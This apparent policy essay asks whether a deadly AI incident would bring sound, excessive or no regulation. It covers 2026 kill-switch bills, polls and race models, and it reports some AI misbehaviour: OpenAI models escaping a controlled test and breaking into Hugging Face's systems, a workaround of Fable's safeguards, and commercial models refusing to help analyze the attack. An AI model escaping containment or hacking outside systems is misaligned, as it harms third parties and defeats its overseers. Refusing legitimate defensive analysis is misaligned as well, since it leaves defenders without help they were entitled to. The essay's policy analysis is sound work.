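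Amazon then found a way around the safeguards on Fable, the public version of Mythos. The government imposed its controls on June 12, and Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, including its own employees. Anthropic restored the models on July 1, after strengthening Fable's safeguards and agreeing to help develop a common scale for rating the severity of such workarounds.

The administration could act this fast because it already had a legal power it could stretch to cover the case, and because its security agencies understood the danger of hacking. It did not need to persuade Congress or wait for public anger. But the controls left no general rule in place. OpenAI said the government had also asked it to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face incident. The release went ahead on July 9 after talks about safeguards.

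### What followed the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody died. Kahn and Forlini asked several specialists whether this would be the "Three Mile Island for AI" that finally brought regulation. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the UK's AI Security Institute, called it a clear warning shot. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge thought it might not lead to regulation by itself, but saw it as one of several alarms in quick succession. Commercial models had refused to help analyze the attack because the work resembled hacking, so Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted defenders to have open models without such restrictions.

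OpenAI disclosed its models' role on July 21. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security step in when a model took a risky action that its developer had not intended, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Two days is very little time to write such a bill, so the sponsors probably had some of it ready, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

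As of November 19, 2026, Congress had not passed the Kill Switch Act (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Bill Gates had argued that mandatory monitoring would be more useful, since AI systems could not yet seize computers and resist shutdown. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress takes over in January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

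A second bill to require shutdown mechanisms, from the Republican senator John Kennedy, failed within days. Kennedy asked the Senate in mid-September to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single senator can block a bill under that procedure, so its failure does not show that a majority opposed it.

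Six House members from both parties proposed a separate bill on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. It would have required independent security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. By December, the main House bill relying on outside checks was the FRONTIER Act, led by the Democrat Lori Trahan. In August, another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, had pressed for a committee to take up the bill in September and to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The Republican Jay Obernolte co-led the original version but had not formally joined the revised one by December 4.

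In Congress, Republican Senator Josh Hawley also sent OpenAI 16 questions as part of a planned subcommittee investigation and gave the company until October 1 to answer. A letter like this can uncover facts, but it does not bind other developers.

OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on September 9. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) urged Congress to legislate before it adjourned and endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support. He attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. But one of his proposals closely fitted the July incident. It would require developers to notify an organization promptly if their models break into its systems.

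Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of the four bills in September. According to LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, one sets up a system for independent organizations to assess new frontier models by 2028, and the other requires a register of AI auditors by 2029. Neither contains a kill switch. Both laws are binding, but their deadlines are too late to do much about another incident in 2027.

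### The Senate talks and the White House accord

In September, the most promising route to a federal law was a negotiation between Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws.

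The talks are weaker evidence of incidents' influence than their timing suggests. People familiar with them told Semafor that the main cause was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving AI might lead to human extinction. Within days, Amodei said that the industry must slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. Even then, senators in both parties expected nothing to pass. Mark Warner, a Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

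The negotiation had stalled by September 29. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the parties had not agreed on a bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. On December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identified three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which came from these talks.

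The White House moved faster by asking less of AI companies. On the day the Senate standstill became public, it announced an executive order and a voluntary accord with six of them. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. By early December, the White House had given the companies until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, with further steps due in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company that misses the deadline will face embarrassment, but the voluntary accord itself creates no legal penalty.

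Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December, though the bills before it had become much stronger. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast the companies' models improve. The Commerce Department could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to take effect.

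The Democrats won both chambers in November, which may help these bills, although Trump had threatened before the election to veto Democratic legislation. It is hard to say how much the Hugging Face incident contributed to the bills, because Coxon's resignation, the companies' own appeals and a series of technology outages followed within four months. The incident clearly prompted some of the early bills and probably made the later ones easier to defend.

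### Support for rules was already high

Americans favored regulating AI well before these events. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed them in March 2024 and again between July 30 and August 7, 2025, when it questioned 1,202 adults from online panels. Its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that respondents read briefings and arguments from both sides before answering. Most found the arguments against regulation convincing, but more found the arguments for it convincing. The main proposals concerned AI that makes important decisions about people, for example in hiring or healthcare, so the results are only indirect evidence of support for regulating frontier models.

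Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on September 30, found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% were opposed. In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, surveyed Americans in early October. Its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Among Republicans, 61% wanted more.

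| Poll | Response | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation | Require a government test before decision-making AI goes into use | 81%, March 2024 | 79%, August 2025 |
| Program for Public Consultation | Let the government audit such AI already in use | 77%, March 2024 | 78%, August 2025 |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | "Little changed" since March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
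| Navigator | Want more regulation of AI | 60%, December 2025 | 66%, October 2026 |
| Navigator | AI is among the top five issues for the president and Congress | 7%, December 2025 | 21%, October 2026 |

The Hugging Face incident happened between Quinnipiac's two polls and had no visible effect on the answers about daily life. That question is a poor measure of fear of catastrophe, since someone can find a chatbot useful at work and still worry about rogue agents. The March poll came after Minab and Tumbler Ridge, so the comparison cannot show whether either of those had an effect.

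The importance people give AI relative to other issues has changed much more than their support for rules. The share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues tripled in ten months. Most of the rise came after August, when the share was still only 11% following the Hugging Face incident. It reached 16% in September and 21% in October. The warnings from inside the industry may have mattered more than the incident, or the incident may have made people more willing to believe them.

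Even at 21%, AI was level with crime and taxes and far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%). These Navigator figures, from a month before the midterms, suggest that most voters had other priorities. After the vote, however, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Newsweek that voters had overwhelmingly rejected Big Tech.

A deadly incident could therefore do more to raise the importance people place on AI than to win new supporters for regulation. Three Mile Island was different because nuclear power had far more supporters than opponents in the polls, and so had more support to lose. Opinion on AI could still harden. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. After many deaths, some people who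 had wanted a slowdown might want a halt instead.

None of these questions asked how people would react to a deadly AI incident. The closest was a Quinnipiac question in which 52% said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about autonomous agents doing so. Many Americans might therefore find it easier to blame an attacker than the model, even if investigators concluded that the model had acted on its own.

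## Would a deadly AI incident bring sound rules, excessive rules or none?

Some people expect a deadly AI incident to bring strong rules. Others expect excessive rules, rules aimed at the wrong problem, or hardly any change. Those who hope for strong rules and those who fear excessive ones often both predict a sharp slowdown in AI development, but disagree about whether it would be good.

### Why a disaster might bring strong rules

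The pseudonymous writer lc argued in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, that people who expect governments to do nothing rely too much on the example of COVID-19. In lc's view, most voters saw the pandemic as a natural misfortune but would see deaths caused by a technology company as something that should never have happened.

In lc's scenario, a company sells an AI agent that customers install in household devices, infrastructure and weapons. Groups of these agents then openly attack and kill large numbers of people. Bereaved families blame the company, politicians compete to denounce it, and Congress creates a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. A commenter added another reason to expect action: unlike pandemic preparation, which costs visible public money, restricting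 an industry sacrifices future growth that few voters will miss.

Blame is unusually easy to assign in this scenario, because the agents kill in public and everyone knows who sold them. Another commenter imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city, where experts still disagreed a year later about whether an AI, human hackers or terrorists had set it off. Others doubted that strict rules in one country would help if research moved abroad or continued in secret. Even lc thought the rules might delay the most dangerous systems only a little.

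Writing for Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, make a more conditional case, which concerns international rules. They think a crisis leads to lasting rules when it meets four conditions:

- People see the event as a shared danger rather than an isolated failure.
- Some institution has enough recognized authority to act quickly.
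- Laws, forums or emergency procedures already exist through which it can act.
- The main governments and companies have reasons to keep cooperating once the fear fades.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 met all four. It struck every major economy at once, economists understood how it was spreading, and central banks and the G20 were already in place. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital requirements for banks, though poorer countries had little say in either. The WannaCry attack led Britain to reorganize its response to cyberattacks but led to little international action, because no international body was responsible for following it up.

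Few AI incidents would meet all four conditions. If an American model released gas from a chemical plant in California, China would suffer no harm and could treat the deaths as an American failure, as other governments did with Three Mile Island. Wilkinson and colleagues' reasoning implies that an AI failure that froze banks in New York, London and Shanghai on the same day might do more to advance international rules than a deadlier accident in one city.

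### The fear of overreaction

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, fears a backlash that would stall a useful technology. Its commentary *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) compares AI with nuclear power. It cites an analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, and says countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before it.

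Those figures probably overstate the accidents' effect, since American orders for reactors had nearly stopped before 1979. The commentary also does not reject all government involvement. CNAS opposed reported plans to dismantle the government's AI Safety Institute, arguing that preventing a disaster now would be the best protection against heavy-handed rules later.

The writer Michael Lind makes a broader case against new AI laws in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (September 2026). He points out that President Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, both think existing law can deal with dangerous AI. Lind agrees, though he says some laws will need changes. He sees AI as a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce, defense and other fields, not as a single thing to regulate.

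That approach would suit a faulty diagnostic tool or a failed ambulance system, which health and safety regulators already know how to investigate. It suits a general-purpose model less, because the same model can write a school essay or attack a power grid, and no single sector's regulator is responsible for it. Existing law also applies mostly after harm has occurred, so courts could compensate the families of 120 victims without anyone checking the next model before its release.

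Lind's point about haste is stronger. Congress made most of the Patriot Act's temporary powers permanent, so a bad rule written in a panic could last for decades. Supporters of regulation also have reason to fear overreach. After COVID-19, many US states took powers away from public-health officials, and an AI regulator that closed harmless services for months might lose its powers in the same way.

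### Rules aimed at the wrong problem

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht warns against counting on a disaster to win support for AI policies. The disaster may come too late, officials may not connect it with AI, or it may draw attention to a lesser problem. Leicht illustrates the warning with the Maginot Line, which France built along its border with Germany in the 1930s and the German army went around in 1940.

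Leicht argues that companies' safeguards may stop amateurs from using AI to do harm, which is good in itself but also prevents the small incidents that would have alerted people. The first successful attack might then come from a determined, well-funded group and be very large. An AI-assisted cyberattack might also look at first like the work of unusually skilled hackers. Governments would then tighten security at power companies and do nothing about the AI models.

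The third danger is that, for example, a deepfake causes a stock market panic and Congress spends its effort on fake videos. Leicht thinks the first big shock matters most because politicians take their positions then and seldom revisit them. He suggests developing better ways to identify AI's part in a harmful event, and building alliances between people who worry about extreme risks and groups, such as unions, that would lead the debate if the shock were about jobs.

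Events in 2026 count against parts of this. Leicht expected near misses to have very little political effect, but the Hugging Face incident killed nobody and still prompted several bills. It took only days to establish that an AI agent was responsible, although OpenAI had the records and chose to come forward, which a criminal group would not do. Congress also kept returning to the subject, and the later bills were stronger than the first.

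The law professor Kate Klonick thinks the incident pushed Congress toward the wrong remedy, a kill switch. OpenAI had lowered its models' safeguards for a test and failed to contain the models, then presented the break-in as a sign of how capable they were. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, argues that this presentation made a poorly run test look like the escape of an almost unstoppable machine, and so made a kill switch seem like the natural answer. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their models, security standards for internal testing, and liability for harm to outsiders.

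Lawmakers don't have to choose a single approach. The AI Kill Switch Act would also require large developers to report safety incidents, with fines of up to $20 million a day, and other House members proposed independent security audits at the same time. A model can be both dangerously capable and badly contained. But Klonick is right that a poor first choice can be hard to undo. Her example is the European-style cookie notice, which people still click through on websites long after it became clear how little it achieves.

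### Why little might change

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development are the most doubtful that a disaster would help their cause. They argue that a disaster warns only people who already have some idea of what it would mean. Suppose an AI system that manages intensive-care equipment causes several thousand deaths. One hospital blames a power failure and another a faulty software update, while lawyers advise everyone to say nothing. By the time investigators identify the AI system as the cause, many people have settled on another explanation. The next such disaster shocks them less because they have heard of something like it before.

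A related argument is that a disaster could increase demand for AI. After an engineered pandemic, governments would want AI to design vaccines. After a cyberattack, companies would buy AI to defend their networks. Generals who saw a rival win a battle with AI-controlled drones would want better drones. This seems plausible given the incentives, and Hugging Face's chief executive had much the same reaction to the July break-in.

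Neither argument rules out a response. About two-thirds of Americans already want more regulation of AI, and officials may act without public pressure, as the June export controls showed. But the campaigners' point holds for Minab, where more than 100 people died and few voters had any reason to see the strike as an AI incident.

### Where the predictions part

Much of the disagreement comes from people picturing different incidents. lc imagines agents that kill in plain view, while Leicht imagines an attack that looks ordinary until investigators report their findings. Both may be right about the incidents they describe, so a forecaster first has to estimate how soon people would blame AI.

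By Slovic's reasoning, public alarm would also depend on how new the harm looked, so an AI agent that evaded its operators would alarm people more than an ambulance failure that killed just as many.

The outcome would also depend on how well governments had prepared. The US Congress already has several serious bills before it, so legislators would need to improvise less than they would have a year earlier. International preparation is much further behind, partly because each government doubts that its rivals would stop.

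### Would rivals keep racing?

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), the economist David Tan argues that even a terrible disaster would not end a race between countries. Tan models two countries competing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The first to deploy it bears the deployment cost and, if the AI is safe, wins the prize. If the AI is unsafe, both countries suffer the same loss.

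Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the AI has a 90% chance of being safe, and the follower gets none of the prize. The leader expects 90 from the prize, minus 10 for deployment and a tenth of the damage from a disaster. The follower expects only a loss equal to a tenth of that damage.

| Cost of a disaster to each country | Leader expects | Follower expects | Advantage of leading |
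|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | −10 | 80 |
| 1,000 | −20 | −100 | 80 |
| 10,000 | −920 | −1,000 | 80 |

The advantage of leading is always 80, because a disaster harms both countries equally and the harm cancels out. In the second row, the leader expects to lose by deploying but would lose more by letting its rival go first. Tan calls the range of such cases the "suicide region", and it grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

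Fear can speed up the race. If each country thinks its own AI is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80%, the advantage of leading is 180 when the harm from a disaster is set at 1,000, and 1,080 when it is set at 10,000. A deadly incident that made leaders more afraid of AI would therefore give each of them another reason to try to win the race.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the winner takes nearly everything, a disaster hurts both countries equally, and waiting does nothing to reduce the danger. Above all, they depend on each country expecting its rival to deploy even if it holds back itself. If both held back, each would get zero, which is better than either result in the second row. The model therefore explains why countries might stay in a race they both regret, but it does not show that they would reject an agreement they trusted.

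Tan accepts that a disaster could matter if it led governments to change the payoffs. Under his formulas, when a disaster would cost 1,000, governments would need to give the follower about 48% of the prize or make the leader liable for an extra 2,000 if its AI proves unsafe. He concedes that nobody could put up enough money to cover a global catastrophe.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by assuming that a country's restraint reduces the danger. In their model, a country can race toward superintelligence, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its system safe. A country that pauses can still win, but is less likely to if its rival races. A safe win is worth 1 and, in the harshest version, a safe loss is worth 0.

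The next table applies their formulas to two evenly matched countries that are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. It shows what the first country can expect if a catastrophe would be five times as bad as a safe win would be good.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| Country races | 0.08 | −0.33 |

If leaders thought a catastrophe would be only as bad as a safe win would be good, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. If they thought it would be between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each country would do best by doing what it expected the other to do. A pause would then hold if they trusted each other, and a race would continue if they did not. Above about 8.9, a country should pause even if its rival races. A deadly incident that raised leaders' estimates from 1 to 5 would therefore make an agreement possible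 but would not by itself bring one about.

An uneven race is harder to stop. A country far behind has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners, so even if its rival had paused, it might keep racing until the cost reached about 4.2.

This model overstates the benefit of a pause, because it assumes that pausing removes the danger completely. It also leaves out the problem of checking whether a rival has stopped. As evidence that governments are growing more worried, Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements, polls, summits and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

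Tan's assumptions fit best when both countries are about to deploy and one country's restraint would change little. Roussel and colleagues' assumptions fit better earlier, when a pause would still leave time for safety work. An incident would probably slow a race more if it came early.

Some writers on AI risk think leaders may act without an incident. Politicians could wait for most past disasters to happen before acting because their own lives were not at stake, but an uncontrolled superintelligence could kill them along with everyone else. Governments also understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had tested one. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament but could not agree on terms, and they built thousands of warheads. Leaders who fear for their own lives have more to lose from a disaster, which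 changes nothing in Tan's model but could make a pause possible in the other one.

### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties now and keep them ready. Each draft would settle the main obligations and leave other parts adjustable, so that negotiators could adapt it to the type of incident, such as a biological attack or a financial collapse. They cite as precedent a US-led proposal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, which was ready years before governments agreed to a phase-down in the 2016 Kigali Amendment. They also recommend emergency hotlines, joint investigations into what caused an incident, and teams of experts from several countries' AI safety institutes.

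Governments also need people who know how to respond to an AI crisis. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) listed 65 things a government might have to do in such a crisis and rated 13 of them against a range of scenarios. They judged that governments could not improvise 12 of the 13 in time. In some scenarios where an AI system escapes control, 12 were indispensable, so a single gap could defeat the response. The researchers made the ratings themselves and describe them as illustrative, but their first recommendation, to decide in advance which agency would lead in each kind of crisis, is sensible and inexpensive.

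Shutdown powers are more contentious. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment to a British cybersecurity bill that would let the government close data centers if an AI system threatened lives, essential services or national security. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government had not endorsed the MPs' amendment when A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* appeared.

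The main objection is that a government could use such a power against a political opponent or a company it disliked. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?* argues that a power controlled by a few people is easy to abuse, but one that needs many people's consent may be used too late. The ratings by Mengesha and colleagues point to the same difficulty. Getting institutions to work together helped in most scenarios but was decisive in only 4% of them. Containing AI systems already in use was decisive in 32%, more than anything else they rated, but it also carries the greatest risk of abuse.

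Safeguards can reduce that risk. Wilkinson and colleagues propose that the law define in advance what triggers emergency powers, and that their use be public and subject to the courts. Under the British amendment, data center operators would get notice where possible and could challenge an order in the High Court, according to TechRound. A court challenge might come too late for a hospital whose records were stored in the same building as the dangerous model. But governments that lack a dedicated shutdown power may still improvise one, as the Trump administration did in June with export controls. Klonick cites a legal scholar's warning that this improvised kill switch has serious due-process problems.
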